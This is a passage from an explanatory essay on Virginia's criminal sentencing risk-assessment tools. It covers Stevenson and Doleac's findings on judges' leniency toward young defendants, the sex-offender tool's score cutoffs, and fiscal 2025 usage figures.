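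Following up the men would not help either. If both judges release people like the 22-year-old, about 25% of them will be reconvicted, whichever judge released them. A high reconviction rate among diverted young people fits either explanation.

When Stevenson and Doleac controlled for their random forest's forecast, which used each person's exact age and a fuller record, judges' leniency towards young defendants barely changed. So judges were not lenient simply because the files showed that these defendants were safer than their scores implied. Judges were also more lenient to women than to men with the same score and, less consistently, to unemployed people, even though unemployment raises the score. A judge might feel mercy for people in these groups, such as a mother with children at home or someone who stole because they were poor.

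Mercy does not explain every departure. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score and recommendation, even after accounting for the fuller forecast. A judge's own f can contain prejudice as well as compassion, so evidence that judges followed a different rule does not establish that their rule was better.

A judge might also agree that a young man is likely to reoffend but fear that prison would make him worse. That fear, like the beliefs in the Dane County trial, would be about the sentence's effect, not blame. Stevenson and Doleac found no support for this fear. People just above the cutoff were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than people just below it, and 6 points less likely within seven. The 8-point estimate looks too large, because being above the cutoff sent only about 6 more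 people in every 100 to jail or prison. The estimates for defendants under 23 were similar to those for all defendants but too imprecise to rely on.

The best evidence would come from asking judges to write down their estimate of each defendant's chance of reconviction before choosing a sentence. In the example, the first judge would write 10% for the younger man and the second 25%. Researchers could then tell a random half of judges the true reconviction rates by age. If told the rates, the first judge would raise the younger man's sentence to 19 months, while the second would keep it at 16.

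Virginia's tool was a poor version of that experiment. Sentences for young offenders rose after it was introduced, perhaps because some judges corrected a mistake, or perhaps only because they deferred to the form. Most of the leniency remained, but the form never gave judges a reconviction rate, so they could still have been underestimating the risk. It still seems to me more likely that the different-rule explanation is wrong about how much it accounts for than that it is wrong altogether.

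Criminal courts have long been openly lenient towards the young, and a mistake about risk could explain all of this leniency only if it were both widespread and lasting.

If the legislature agrees with the judges about youth, it could write that view into f and leave the risk estimate unchanged. Raising the cutoff by 13 points for defendants under 23 would exactly cancel their age points. Removing age from the score and recalculating the other points would be worse, because most young people are unmarried. Marital status would then pick up part of the effect of age, and an unmarried man of 55 would look riskier than he is.

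### A separate tool for sex offenders

Since July 2001, Virginia has used its other risk tool for the opposite purpose, to allow longer sentences for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. The commission studied 579 sex offenders and chose factors that predicted a new arrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years. The factors include age, education, employment, the offender's relationship with the victim and earlier arrests.

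A score of 28 or more always brings a recommendation of prison and raises the top of the recommended range, while the bottom and the midpoint stay the same. If the range originally ended at six years, the new maximum is:

| Score | Increase in the maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 28–33 | 50% | 9 years |
| 34–43 | 100% | 12 years |
| 44 or more | 300% | 24 years |

Risk can only permit a milder punishment under the diversion rule, whereas here it can only permit a harsher one. A higher score raises the maximum punishment, which limiting retributivism would allow only if the offender deserved that higher maximum anyway.

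Judges again used the score both to lengthen and to shorten sentences. Sex offenders just above the lowest cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But for rape, the only offence in this part of the analysis, average sentences fell by about 24% after the tool's introduction, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects a judge from public anger if a lenient sentence goes badly, and several judges told them this.

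Judges now rarely use the higher maximums. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted 133 people in fiscal 2025 whose scores raised the top of their sentencing range, and its percentages imply that eight received a sentence in the added part of the range.

### The tools today

Virginia still used both tools in fiscal 2025, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* includes the scoring factors and results for individual cases. The commission has replaced the diversion tool since the period that Stevenson and Doleac mainly studied. After a new study of reoffending between 2010 and 2012, it adopted separate tools for drug offenders and for larceny and fraud because they predicted more accurately. It also removed employment and marital status as factors. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision altered incarceration, sentence lengths,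 racial disparities or reoffending.

Officials assessed 4,225 people in fiscal 2025 and recommended 49% of them for an alternative, about twice the share that the legislature originally had in mind. Judges gave an alternative to 49.3% of those recommended. That share was 45% to 50% in the early years and gradually fell to 35% to 40% by 2017, so it seems to have recovered, if the counts are comparable. About a third of the alternatives that judges used included a jail term in place of prison.

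Since July 2021, judges have also been able to be lenient regardless of the risk score. If a judge finds that a defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial help to the authorities, the bottom of the recommended range drops to zero, provided it was three years or less. Judges made such a finding in 17.8% of all cases in fiscal 2025. The 22-year-old cocaine seller, seven points above the cutoff, could now avoid prison within the guidelines if the judge found that he had expressed remorse.
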